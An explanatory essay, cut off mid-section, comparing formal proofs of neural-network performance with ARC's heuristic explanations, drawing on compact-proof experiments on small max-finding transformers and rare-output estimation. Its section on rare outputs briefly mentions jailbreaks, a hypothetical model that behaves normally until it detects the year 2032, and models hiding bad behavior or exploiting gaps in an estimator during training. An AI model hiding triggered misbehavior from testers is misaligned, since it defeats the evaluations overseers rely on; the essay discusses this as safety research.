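# Whether heuristic explanations of neural networks avoid the length of proofs

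## Proofs, heuristic estimates and four ways to count their cost

A neural network computes its answers using its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the answers are good. Anyone who has the weights can follow the arithmetic for a single input, but predicting how the network will behave over all inputs is much harder. The usual method is to test the network on a sample of inputs and use the average result as a guide to the rest.

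Two other approaches reason from the weights. One is to try to prove a lower bound on the network's performance. The other is to look for a heuristic explanation, a description of structure in the network from which an algorithm computes a best estimate of its behavior, without proof. Proofs of such bounds tend to be either extremely long or too weak to use. Advocates of heuristic explanations think that dropping the demand for proof removes this problem, while critics suspect that it reappears elsewhere.

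### What a proof about a network costs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms precisely enough to measure. Its setup has one trained network, a probability distribution over inputs paired with their correct answers, and a rule that scores each output, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A performance bound is a proven statement that the network's average score over the distribution, s, is at least some number b. The bound covers all the inputs at once for that particular set of weights, whereas most earlier verification work dealt with small disturbances around single inputs.

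The first part of such a proof is a general argument that a certain program, run on any network of the given type, never returns a number above that network's true score. The second is the full record of running the program on the network in question. The argument is short compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues ignore it and measure proof length by the size of the record, which they estimate in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers). Tightness is the ratio b/s, which is 1 when the bound equals the true score. A bound near zero is vacuous.

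Two proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy are always available. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, and its bound is exact. The null proof asserts that the network is right at least 0% of the time, which is true of any network and requires no computation. Brute force quickly becomes infeasible as inputs get longer. The small language models that Wu and Hilton (2024) studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts.

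Anything between the two extremes has to replace some of the checking with understanding, which is usually partial. Suppose a network answers correctly whenever none of its 100 parts misfires, and each part has been shown to misfire on exactly 1% of inputs, but nobody knows which inputs. If the 100 sets of bad inputs never overlap, they cover every input, and the network could always be wrong. If they coincide, it is right at least 99% of the time. Given only what has been shown so far, the best provable lower bound on its accuracy is 0%.

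To do better, the prover must establish which parts misfire together, which requires running inputs unless the prover has some insight into why they misfire. The length problem is that the prover must assume the worst about any interaction left uncomputed, which lowers the bound, while computing the interaction lengthens the proof. Where nobody understands the interactions, keeping the bound useful means computing more of them, until the proof approaches a check of every input. Gross and colleagues measured this trade-off on small networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers, and found that proofs that took less computation gave looser bounds.

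The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work, concluded from it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. This is because a proof has to cover every way in which a network's parts could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. In the invented network, the misfires probably follow no special arrangement, and the absence of a special arrangement is very hard to prove.

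### Estimating without proof

The digits of pi show the same difficulty. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are 0, but 1/10 is the best guess because no one knows of anything in the definition of pi that favors one digit over another. It remains the best guess until someone points out a pattern. This argument starts from the definition of pi and assumes that pi has no structure beyond what people have noticed. Counting digits would instead be sampling, an inference from seen digits to unseen ones.

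ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the general idea and credits the mathematician Terence Tao with an earlier statement of it. The presumption of independence is the default assumption that quantities are unrelated unless someone has given a reason to think otherwise. If we know the averages E[X] and E[Y] but nothing about how X and Y are related, we should estimate E[XY] as E[X] × E[Y]. Similarly, we should estimate the probability that two events both happen as the product of their probabilities.

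For the invented network, the presumption of independence gives 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, whereas the proof gave 0%. Suppose someone notices that fifty of the parts depend on the same feature of the input and always fail together. That leaves 51 separate ways to fail, and the estimate rises to 60%. Proving the same fact would raise the bound only to 49%, because the 51 remaining failures might still all occur on different inputs.

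An estimate of this kind is defeasible, meaning open to revision when someone points out further structure. Christiano and colleagues distinguish defeasibility from ordinary chance, using an example from prime numbers. A random number below N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume independence, the expected number of pairs of consecutive primes below a million is a million divided by (ln 1,000,000)², or about 5,200. The true count is one, the pair 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The same presumption would also have assigned probability 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many such pairs. The probabilities from a heuristic argument account for chance but not for the possibility that someone has missed a relevant reason.

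Usually the corrections are smaller. For primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, the known corrections together raise the simple estimate by about 30%. Only a proof can rule out further corrections. The estimate is much easier to get than a proof because it uses only the correlations people have noticed so far.

ARC would like to mechanize this kind of reasoning. A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and either accepts the proof or returns no verdict. A heuristic estimator, as Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) define it in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, takes a quantity Y and an argument π and returns an estimate, written G(Y | π). It returns a number even without an argument, and revises that number as it receives arguments. The 2022 paper listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as that the estimate of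 a sum equals the sum of the estimates, and its authors knew of no algorithm with all six. The 2024 paper still calls the estimator hypothetical. Workable estimators exist for narrower tasks, so the comparison with proofs is between a mature technique and a partly built one.

### Where the cost can fall

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, published a critique of its program, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). In a 2026 reply under the post, an ARC researcher adds the computing budget m to the notation, writing the estimator as G_m(X | π). This gives four separate things to count. Explanation length is the size of π, the written explanation. Estimation time is m, the computation needed to turn π into a number. Search cost is the effort of finding π. Residual error is the distance between the estimate and the true value of X.

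Whether a heuristic explanation is shorter than a proof can depend on which of the four measures is used. For explanation length, ARC hopes that a network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation of roughly a trillion parameters. That would be far shorter than a check of every input, but still too long for anyone to read. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) accepts that the explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, since an algorithm will use it.

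We can learn little from an explanation's length alone, because "run every input" is an explanation one line long. Mark Xu, a co-author of the 2022 paper, made the related point on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, that exhaustive calculation always yields a heuristic argument, so the idea has content only if the argument must be compact. The exhaustive calculation is as long as the brute-force proof if written out in full, but as an instruction it is very short and leaves all the computation to estimation time.

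Estimation time is also the fairer match for proof length. Gross and colleagues count the computation needed to run a program and ignore the text of the argument behind it, so the comparable quantity is the arithmetic an estimate needs once the explanation is available. By this measure, an explanation much longer than any human proof can still do better than a proof, and a one-line explanation can do worse. Experiments therefore compare computation with accuracy, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* for cumulant propagation, a method that passes summary statistics through a network instead of sample inputs.

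The length of a proof doesn't measure how hard it was to find. A proof may take years to find, but once it exists it can be checked, and how long the search took doesn't affect whether it is correct. With a heuristic explanation, the search affects how far the explanation can be trusted, because the estimate is only as good as the effort spent looking for structure that would overturn it. An explanation could also be short and quick to use but too hard for anyone to find. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC once called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk in its plan, because it had no simple story for why the task should be tractable.

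The slack in a proof can only make a proven bound of 49% too low, whereas residual error can make an estimate of 60% too high or too low. The calculation behind the estimate doesn't show how far off it is.

Improving one of the four measures can worsen another. In the invented network, a complete account of the overlaps would cover 4,950 pairs of parts, 161,700 triples, and every larger group. Recording only the pairs keeps the explanation short but leaves whatever the triples would have contributed as residual error. Computing the triples afresh for each question increases estimation time. If a single hidden cause accounts for all the overlaps, one sentence could replace the whole list, but somebody has to find the cause.

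### Why rare outputs raise the stakes

Sampling a few thousand test inputs gives a good estimate of a network's average score with little compute, so for that purpose it is an alternative to both proofs and heuristic explanations. It works poorly for very rare outputs, which include some of those that worry safety researchers most.

Wu and Hilton define the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has some property, given a specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. With n samples and a probability far below 1/n, the observed frequency is almost always zero, so a tester can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. To get reference values for outputs with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, they ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each model and input distribution, which was feasible because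 the models had between one and four layers.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. A service that sends a billion replies a day would produce a one-in-a-billion output about once a day. Rare inputs can also become common after testing, because some users look for jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's safeguards). FAR.AI's *Low probability estimation* reports Hilton's example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so testers who never simulate that year will see nothing wrong.

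A performance bound does little to rule out rare harmful outputs unless it is extremely tight. A proof that a model behaves well on at least 99.9% of inputs still allows harm on up to one input in a thousand, and the bound must hold to the ninth decimal place to exclude an output that occurs once in a billion inputs. Heuristic estimates reach probabilities this small easily, perhaps too easily. If two safeguards each fail on one input in a million, the presumption of independence puts the chance that both fail at one in 10^12. But if a single trick defeats both, the chance is one in a million, and a test on 100,000 inputs would probably show no failure in either case.

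Wu and Hilton tested the presumption of independence on real language models. One of their methods splits a model's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines parts from different samples, so that 2^16 real samples yield 2^32 synthetic ones. This method did better than naive sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the output whose probability is being estimated and then corrects for the bias the search introduces. Importance sampling will probably fail where such inputs are hard to find, as they would be in a model that hid its bad behavior well.

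ARC wants to use these estimates to train models as well as to measure them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes estimating how often a model behaves catastrophically and training it until the estimate is acceptably small. An unnoticed error would then both make the estimate wrong and distort training, which would push the model toward anything that lowers the estimate, including exploiting gaps in the explanation. ARC therefore requires the estimator to hold up against an adversary.

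Researchers take three main positions on whether heuristic explanations avoid the length of proofs. ARC holds that an explanation about as large as the network should let an algorithm estimate the network's behavior at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Skeptics such as Matolcsi answer that the difficulty shifts to finding the explanation and deciding what it should cover. Others would keep using proofs, even though they are long or give loose bounds, because a proven bound can't overstate a network's performance, and its tightness measures how faithful someone's understanding of the network is.

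## Why proofs about a network become long or weak

All sides of the dispute accept the same measurements of how much computation a proof takes. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks on a single task, wrote 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy, and ran every strategy on every network. They could also run the networks on every possible input, so they could compare each proven bound with the true accuracy. They chose the simplest setting they could to find out whether formal reasoning about a network can ever take less computation than brute force, and found that it can take millions of times less. But reducing the computation further lowered the proven accuracy from 95% to below 30%, and much of that loss comes from small leftovers in the weights that nobody could explain.

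### The task and the network

The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest of them. There are 64^4 such sequences, about 16.8 million, and the proofs treat them all as equally likely. Four is the longest sequence length for which a brute-force proof was feasible. Each network trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total, and training took under an hour on an ordinary processor. The trained networks answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly on average.

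Each network is a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It has about 8,300 weights and a single layer with one attention head, which lets one position in the input use information from the others. It has no MLP layers, the blocks that alternate with attention in a full-sized transformer.

The answer comes from the last position. There the network gives each of the four numbers a score, and it converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total (the softmax function). The output is a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute, plus a contribution from the last number that bypasses attention. With so few parts, anyone can rewrite the whole computation exactly as five lookup tables:

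- an attention table, 64 by 64, with the score that each number in the sequence receives for each possible last number;
- a copying table, 64 by 64, with the amount that each number, when it receives attention, adds to the total of each possible answer;
- a direct table, 64 by 64, with the amount that the last number adds to each answer without passing through attention;
- two small tables, 64 by 4 and 4 by 64, with corrections for a number's position in the sequence.

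The answer with the highest total wins.

Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered one network and then checked the same features in all 151. In the attention table, a number's score rises steadily with its size and hardly depends on the last number in the sequence. Each step up multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, so in the sequence 50, 49, 10, 3, the number 50 gets about 77% of the weight and 49 gets almost all the rest. In the copying table, the largest entry in nearly every number's row is for that same number, so attention to 50 raises the total for the answer 50 more than for any other. The exceptions are the rows for numbers up to about 6, which decide the answer only in the roughly 0.01% of sequences where all four numbers are that small.

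The entries in the direct table and the position tables are small. Setting the position part of the attention scores to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. The explanation is therefore short. The network gives most attention to the largest number and copies whatever gets attention.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

Interpretability researchers, who reverse-engineer trained networks, have a standard test called ablation. They zero out the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out and check whether the network still works. The result shows what happens when those parts are zero, whereas a proof must hold for whatever they contribute on any input. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, in which the prover sets the unexplained parts to the values that do the most damage and counts an input as correct only if the network still gets it right.

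A proof becomes weak when the worst case it allows for is too pessimistic. A prover who assumes only that attention produces a weighted average must allow for all the weight falling on the worst item. The network would then ignore the largest number completely, so the resulting lower bound on accuracy is 0%. To get a better bound, the prover has to use facts about which weights can occur.

The brute-force proof avoids the problem by running the network on all 16.8 million sequences. It takes an estimated 2^47 operations, about 140 trillion, and its bound equals the true average of 0.9992.

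The next proof uses the five tables and a theorem about weighted averages. In the sequence 12, 40, 57, 30, the largest number is 57 and the last is 30, so 12 and 40 are distractors. One copy of each distractor can't favor a wrong answer more than two copies of the worse one. If the network is right on 12, 12, 57, 30 and on 40, 40, 57, 30, it must therefore be right on the original sequence. The prover needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one distractor. The number of these sequences grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 possible numbers), hence the name "cubic proof". It takes about 2^25 operations, or 33 million, about four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an accuracy of 0.953 on average.

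The missing 4.6 percentage points come from the prover assuming the worst order of the numbers and the worst effect of position in each case, including combinations that no real sequence would produce. Still, most of the saving came from a modest understanding of the network. The cubic proof uses the facts that the network splits into separate paths and that position hardly matters, but not the finding that attention rises with the size of the number.

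This saving grows with longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With 20 numbers, brute force would take around 2^148 operations, which they estimate is 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof takes about 2^29 operations, finishes in under two minutes and proves an accuracy of at least 88.4%. For 5 and 10 numbers, it proves at least 94.1% and 91.4%. The researchers had to estimate the true accuracy of these larger networks by importance sampling because they could not run every input.

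### Going below the cubic cost

A shorter proof has to treat the largest number, the last number and the distractor two at a time and assume the worst case for the third.

Suppose the largest number is 57 and the prover doesn't look up which smaller numbers accompany it. With full attention, a typical smaller number could add about 43 to some wrong answer relative to the right one. The largest number usually gives the right answer a margin of at least 7. A number one below the largest gets about a third as much weight, so it could add around 13, enough to overturn the answer. A number three below could add only about 1.1, and one four below about 0.3. The prover therefore counts as correct only sequences in which the largest number leads every smaller one by some minimum amount, typically between 1 and 5. It counts the rest as wrong, although the network gets nearly all of them right. This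 step alone gives up about 6.9% of sequences.

Finding the right minimum leads takes a lot of computation, and the simplest method takes more than the brute-force proof does. But the finished proof only has to list the leads and check that they work, so the search doesn't add to its length.

A bound also gets weaker when a proof takes the worst case of each quantity separately. Suppose one quantity is 10 on Mondays and -10 on Tuesdays, and another is -10 on Mondays and 10 on Tuesdays. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives -20. Now suppose the second quantity also depends slightly on the weather. A better method averages it over the weather, adds that average to the first quantity for each day, and takes a separate worst case only for the small effect of the weather. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. It helps only if the prover knows which variable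 matters little, and here that knowledge came from reverse-engineering the network. The trick raises the sub-cubic proof's bound from 0.349 to 0.702, and both versions take about 2^21 (two million) operations.

The remaining proofs simplify the tables themselves. Any table of numbers is a sum of simple tables, each a column pattern multiplied by a row pattern. Singular value decomposition, a standard algorithm, finds these simple tables and gives each a size, called its singular value. In the attention table of the most closely studied network, the largest has a size of about 7,440 and the next just under 15. The largest represents the rule "attend to larger numbers", so a low-rank proof computes it exactly and only bounds the rest.

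The proven accuracy depends heavily on how the prover bounds the leftover. Only differences within a row can change the outcome, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the weights as they were. Bounding the leftover in the attention table by its largest singular value gives a proven accuracy of 0.284, while bounding the differences within rows directly gives 0.675 for about the same computation. In the direct table, the singular-value method gives a bound of only 0.0000034. That covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, fewer than the 64 in which all four numbers are the same.

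The table below gives averages over the 151 networks. In the formulas, v is the vocabulary size (64), k is the sequence length (4) and d is the width of the network's internal matrices (32).

| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
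| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention table | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank direct table | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.633 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank in both tables | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.610 | 2^13 |
| Quadratic attention table | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |
| Quadratic in both tables | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.283 | 2^13 |

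The operation counts stop falling after the sub-cubic proof. The low-rank and quadratic proofs check one or both tables in a way that scales better but gives a weaker bound. On networks this small, any operations they save disappear when the counts are rounded to a power of two. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, like that of the language models Wu and Hilton studied, each 64-by-64 table here would have about 2.3 billion entries instead of 4,096, and a prover would have a strong reason to avoid filling them in. The lower half of the table of proofs therefore shows how much the bound would weaken at scale, but not how many operations would be saved.

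### How much understanding helps

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much a proof leaves to brute checking. It is the number of free values that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behavior completely, given the structure the proof relies on. In the brute-force proof, the network is a black box that assigns 64 totals to each of 16.8 million sequences, which makes 2^30 values. The cubic proof replaces the black box with the five tables, which together hold 12,800 values, or 2^14 to the nearest power of two.

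Across the strategies, proofs that take fewer operations tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, which seems right, because most of the trend in the table comes from two large steps, from brute force to the cubic proof and from there to the sub-cubic proofs. The seven sub-cubic proofs differ by about a factor of two on either measure, and the trend sometimes reverses among them. For example, the low-rank attention proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the plain sub-cubic proof but takes slightly more operations, partly because the prover must check that the decomposition is valid.

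Better evidence comes from the parts of the proofs that the researchers could not shorten. Every formula below the cubic one still contains the term v²d, which in the quadratic proofs is the computation needed to multiply out the copying table. The researchers know what this table does, but they can't explain how matrices only 32 wide produce a 64-by-64 table whose diagonal stands out in almost every row. Without that explanation, they found no quick way to confirm that the matrices do. They understand the attention table better and could check it without multiplying it out, though this gave the weaker bound shown above.

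Even when proofs are the same length, they give tighter bounds for some networks than for others. Some of the strategies treat the attention table as a single pattern plus a leftover, and how well this description fits varies across the 151 networks. The ratio between the two largest singular values measures the fit, and it averages about 620, with a standard deviation of about 130. The bound is tighter where the ratio is higher. The trend is clearest for the method that bounds the leftover by its largest singular value, where the fitted line rises by about two percentage points of tightness for every 100 added to the ratio and accounts for 41% of the variation between networks. On the networks trained with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, it accounts for between 22% and 42%. The effect is modest, since a network one standard deviation above average gains fewer than three points.

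This finding seems to conflict with the table, where the proofs that use the most understanding have the worst bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute the conflict to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend inside each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful description of the network gives a tighter bound. But researchers mostly use understanding to move to a shorter kind of proof, and a shorter proof discards more detail. Unless someone can compress the network without loss, even a good shorter description will lose some accuracy.

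Proofs can also improve our understanding of a network. When the researchers replaced every row of the direct table with the average row, the bound barely changed, which showed that the direct path contributes nearly the same thing whatever the last number is. They could also run all the strategies on a network and infer from the best one where the network has structure. Still, they say that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight about these networks. They mostly gained their understanding beforehand, through ordinary interpretability work.

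### Small errors that compound

The steepest drop in the table, from 0.675 to 0.316, comes from one further saving in computation on the attention table. The network stores four weight matrices whose product is the attention table: one that encodes the last number, two that belong to the attention head, and one that encodes the number receiving attention. Multiplying them out gives the table exactly but takes a number of operations that grows with v²d. To avoid that computation, the prover must reason about the four matrices without forming the full product.

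Gross and colleagues do this by splitting each matrix into its largest patterns and a leftover. They take two patterns out of each encoding matrix and one out of each matrix in the attention head. The product of the four sums then has 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. In 35 of them, at least one factor is a simple pattern, so the term can be calculated exactly with little computation. The last term is the product of the four leftovers, and the proof must bound how far it could shift attention from one number to another.

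This term is actually small. In the closely studied network, the largest difference between two entries in the same row is 1.85. Before the network scales the scores down, each step up in the number raises the score by about 7, so the term is worth about a quarter of one step and can hardly ever change the answer. A prover who multiplies out all four matrices will see this. Other provers have to rely on limits that take less computation, which the next table compares. Its last column divides each limit by 7 to show how far ahead the largest number must be for its lead to outweigh the worst case.

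| How the prover limits the leftover term | How the cost grows | Largest possible difference | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | v²d | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some, bound the rest by differences within rows | vd² | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | vd² | 43 | 6 |
| Bound one matrix at a time by differences within rows | vd | 97 | 14 |
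| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four | vd | 2,732 | 400 |

The last row is useless, because no number between 0 and 63 can lead another by 400. With the limit of 97, the largest number must lead by about 14, plus the three or so that the sub-cubic method always needs. In about a third of all sequences, the largest number leads every smaller one by at least 17. This rough estimate is close to the bound of 0.29 that the researchers report for this network when they use the 97 limit and also simplify the direct table. In their main text, they call the result of simplifying each matrix separately a trivial bound on performance. That description fits the cruder methods, but the best one proves 0.29, which is not vacuous, though it is far below the true 0.999.

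The worst case is much larger than the true value because a proof can't assume that positive and negative terms cancel. Each entry in a product of two of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms, some positive and some negative. If the signs follow no pattern, most of the sum cancels, leaving about √32, or 5.7, times the size of a typical term. The prover must allow for the signs lining up, which would make the sum 32 times the size of a term. That overstates the typical case by a factor of about 5.7 for one multiplication, and by about 180 for the three multiplications needed to combine four matrices. The cleverest of the methods that need little compute improves on this rough estimate, but its bound of 97 is still 52 times the true value of 1.85.

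This problem is called compounding structureless error. Each of the four leftovers is small and looks like noise, with values that roughly follow a bell curve. The researchers found nothing in them that would make the errors line up, but they had no short argument that the errors don't. The only fix they found was to multiply the matrices together, the computation they had hoped to avoid. Multiplying out some of the matrices lowers the limit to 5.67 and takes an amount of computation between the two extremes.

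To test how noise-like the leftovers are, the researchers also replaced the values in the four leftover matrices with random ones drawn from the same distribution and again measured the largest difference within a row. Over 100 trials it averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers have a little structure. The errors are larger where the numbers are larger. The paper suggests that training left them there because a large maximum usually exceeds the next-largest number by more, so noise does less harm. An estimate that treated the leftovers as pure noise would have been about 30% too low, but still much nearer the truth than the best limit that any proof got without the full product, which was three times too high. On this network the mistake would have been harmless, since both 1.31 and 1.85 are far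 below one step.

Gross and colleagues interpret their loose bounds in two ways. In one passage, they treat a loose bound as a sign of gaps in understanding and expect bounds to tighten as interpretability improves. In another, they speculate that for many networks there is no short, humanly intelligible reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. In that case, even a complete account of every pattern in the network would leave parts whose effect the prover could only determine by computation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the copying table is an obvious gap in understanding while the attention leftovers look much more like noise. ARC's conclusion that guarantees won't scale depends on the second explanation often being true of large networks.

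### How far the result reaches

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the task is a toy. The network has one layer, no MLP layers and no layer normalization, a rescaling step that ordinary transformers apply throughout. Every proof except brute force depends on rewriting the network exactly as five tables, which isn't possible with MLP layers because they apply a nonlinear function to many values at once. The theorem about distractors applies to tasks that involve retrieving one element from a sequence, but most of what a language model does is different. As a first test beyond attention, the researchers planned to extend the method to a one-layer transformer with MLP layers that does modular addition. Later compact proofs cover other tasks.

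The operation counts used as a proxy for proof length are estimates from code that tracks matrix shapes and adds up the approximate number of operations in each step. For the brute-force proof, the growth formula without its constant factor gives about 2^37 operations, a thousand times fewer than the reported 2^47. For the other proofs, the two figures differ by a factor of about ten. The claim that the cubic proof needs four million times fewer operations than the brute-force proof therefore deserves less weight than the claim that its advantage grows with sequence length, which follows from the formulas alone.

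These results fall short of a finished guarantee in two more ways. The theorems are about exact real numbers, but the computer that evaluates the bound rounds at every step. Gross and colleagues leave for future work a proof that rounding doesn't invalidate the bound, though they think existing methods could supply one. The bounds also assume that all input sequences are equally likely. The proofs bound groups of inputs separately and then add the results, so a prover can reweight the groups for a different distribution. But the new bound may be weak if the proof used little computation on the inputs that have become common.

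Depth is probably a more serious obstacle than any of these. The errors in the attention table built up over three matrix multiplications inside one layer, and a large language model has dozens of layers, each passing its errors on to the next. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Gross and colleagues list an exponential blowup in the number of layers among the problems they would have to suppress before compact proofs could scale. They suggest three remedies for the compounding errors: training the network further to remove them, sampling, and heuristic arguments. The first changes the network so that a proof becomes possible, and the other two would give up the worst-case guarantee.

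## The case that giving up proof removes the cost

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursues the last of those remedies, heuristic arguments, because it thinks the worst-case guarantee is what makes proofs long. Jacob Hilton explained its reasoning in June 2024, in the post accompanying the release of the compact-proofs paper. He agrees with Gross and colleagues that understanding a network shortens a proof about it, but he doubts that any amount of understanding would shorten a proof about a large network enough, because "the notion of proof is too strict".

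Proofs about a neural network are long because of the many interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. To drop one from a proof, the prover must show that it does no harm, which means proving a lack of structure. Hilton argues that structure is usually absent, but that its absence is usually impossible to prove.

### Structure that probably isn't there

His examples come from mathematics, computer science and physics. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Tripling an odd number and adding 1 always gives an even number. If the results are otherwise as good as random, you can halve them twice on average before reaching the next odd number. Tripling and then halving twice multiplies a number by about 3/4, so the numbers should shrink. Nobody has turned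 this into a proof, and natural generalizations of the problem are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

SHA-256 is a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input produces a string of all zeros. If we assume that the inputs to each internal operation are independent, every output bit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so a single input has a 1 in 2^256 chance of giving all zeros. There are 2^256 inputs, so the chance that at least one works is about 63%. Christiano and colleagues think an argument revising this estimate by as little as 2^-128 would be a major development in codebreaking.

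Christiano and colleagues take an example from physics, a gas spreading through a room, and work through a small version with 15 balls on a frictionless pool table. The balls start at random places in the left half, each moving at one meter per second in a random direction. We want the probability that most of them are in the left half 20 seconds later. An exact description takes 60 numbers, four for each ball, and their joint distribution soon becomes too complicated to write down. If we presume that different balls are independent, we need only one distribution over four numbers, which a computer can follow through time. After 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be in either half, so the answer is very close to 50%. The same calculation would take no longer for 10^20 gas molecules, which nobody could simulate individually.

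A proof would have to deal with the cases where the estimate fails. For example, if all the balls happen to travel almost straight up and down the table, they never leave the left half. Christiano and colleagues add that the estimate would be completely wrong for a physical system that gave rise to complex life, so a proof of its accuracy would have to show that life rarely evolves in that system.

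Hilton proposes assuming that there is no structure and then looking for exceptions, so that an explanation needs to describe only the relations that exist and matter. Christiano and colleagues also require that an estimator respect proofs. For any proof that a quantity is at least zero, there should be a corresponding heuristic argument that keeps the estimate from falling below zero, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. If that argument is about as long as the proof, giving up proof never makes an explanation much longer, and it can make one far shorter when most of the proof consists of ruling things out. But such an estimator is still hypothetical.

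The default has a good record in number theory. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since without a formal standard they could accept a weak argument. The presumption of independence also gives the right answer where Leonhard Euler was wrong. He conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. The heuristic predicts infinitely many exceptions, spread very thinly, and mathematicians found one in 1988. The smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

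### A thousand small errors

An example shows what a network analyst would gain by giving up proof. Suppose a network's answer stays correct as long as its leftover errors add up to between −1 and 1. There are 1,000 of these errors, each of size 0.01 and either positive or negative.

If all 1,000 errors of 0.01 have the same sign, they total 10, which is ten times the limit, so a proof based only on the sizes of the errors fails. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel, and the typical total is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. The total then reaches the limit of 1 only when one sign outnumbers the other by at least 550 to 450. This happens less than 0.2% of the time, so the heuristic estimate is that the answer stays the same about 99.8% of the time.

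A prover could try to close the gap by showing that each error averages zero and that no two errors are correlated, which means checking 499,500 pairs. Even then, Chebyshev's inequality, the standard theorem for such cases, guarantees only that the answer stays the same on 90% of inputs, because larger groups of errors could still be related. The estimate gives a figure of 99.8% without checking any pairs. The attention table that Gross and colleagues studied had the same kind of gap, with a worst-case limit of 97 on an error whose true size was 1.85.

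Now suppose that all 1,000 signs agree on every input, for a reason nobody has noticed. The true total is 10 and the answer is always wrong, but the estimate is still 0.32, and nothing in the calculation shows the error. Once someone notices the common cause, the estimate rises to 10 and the conclusion reverses. A few test inputs would expose this mistake, but ordinary testing won't find it if the signs agree on only one input in a billion.

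Much weaker relations also spoil the estimate. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.01, the typical total rises from 0.32 to about 1.05, and the answer fails on roughly a third of inputs. A researcher would need tens of thousands of test inputs to tell a correlation that small from zero in any single pair, but could find the problem quickly by measuring the total directly.

In one case from mathematics, the warning was weak. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence gives probability 1 that whole-number solutions exist, and it predicts about three with a and b up to a million. There are none, but that would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so the failed search is only weak evidence of a mistake. A fixed formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one through this formula. If there are no small solutions,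 there are therefore none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found the formula centuries before anyone proved the rest of Fermat's last theorem, but Christiano and colleagues still call the observation "extremely non-trivial".

### What interpretability researchers already assume

Hilton points out that people who reverse-engineer networks already rely on this kind of default. In his example, from an image-processing network, an early neuron that detects curves feeds into a later neuron that also detects curves. Researchers looked at the weights connecting the two, arranged in a 5-by-5 grid of positions, and treated this connection as part of the explanation of how the later neuron detects curves.

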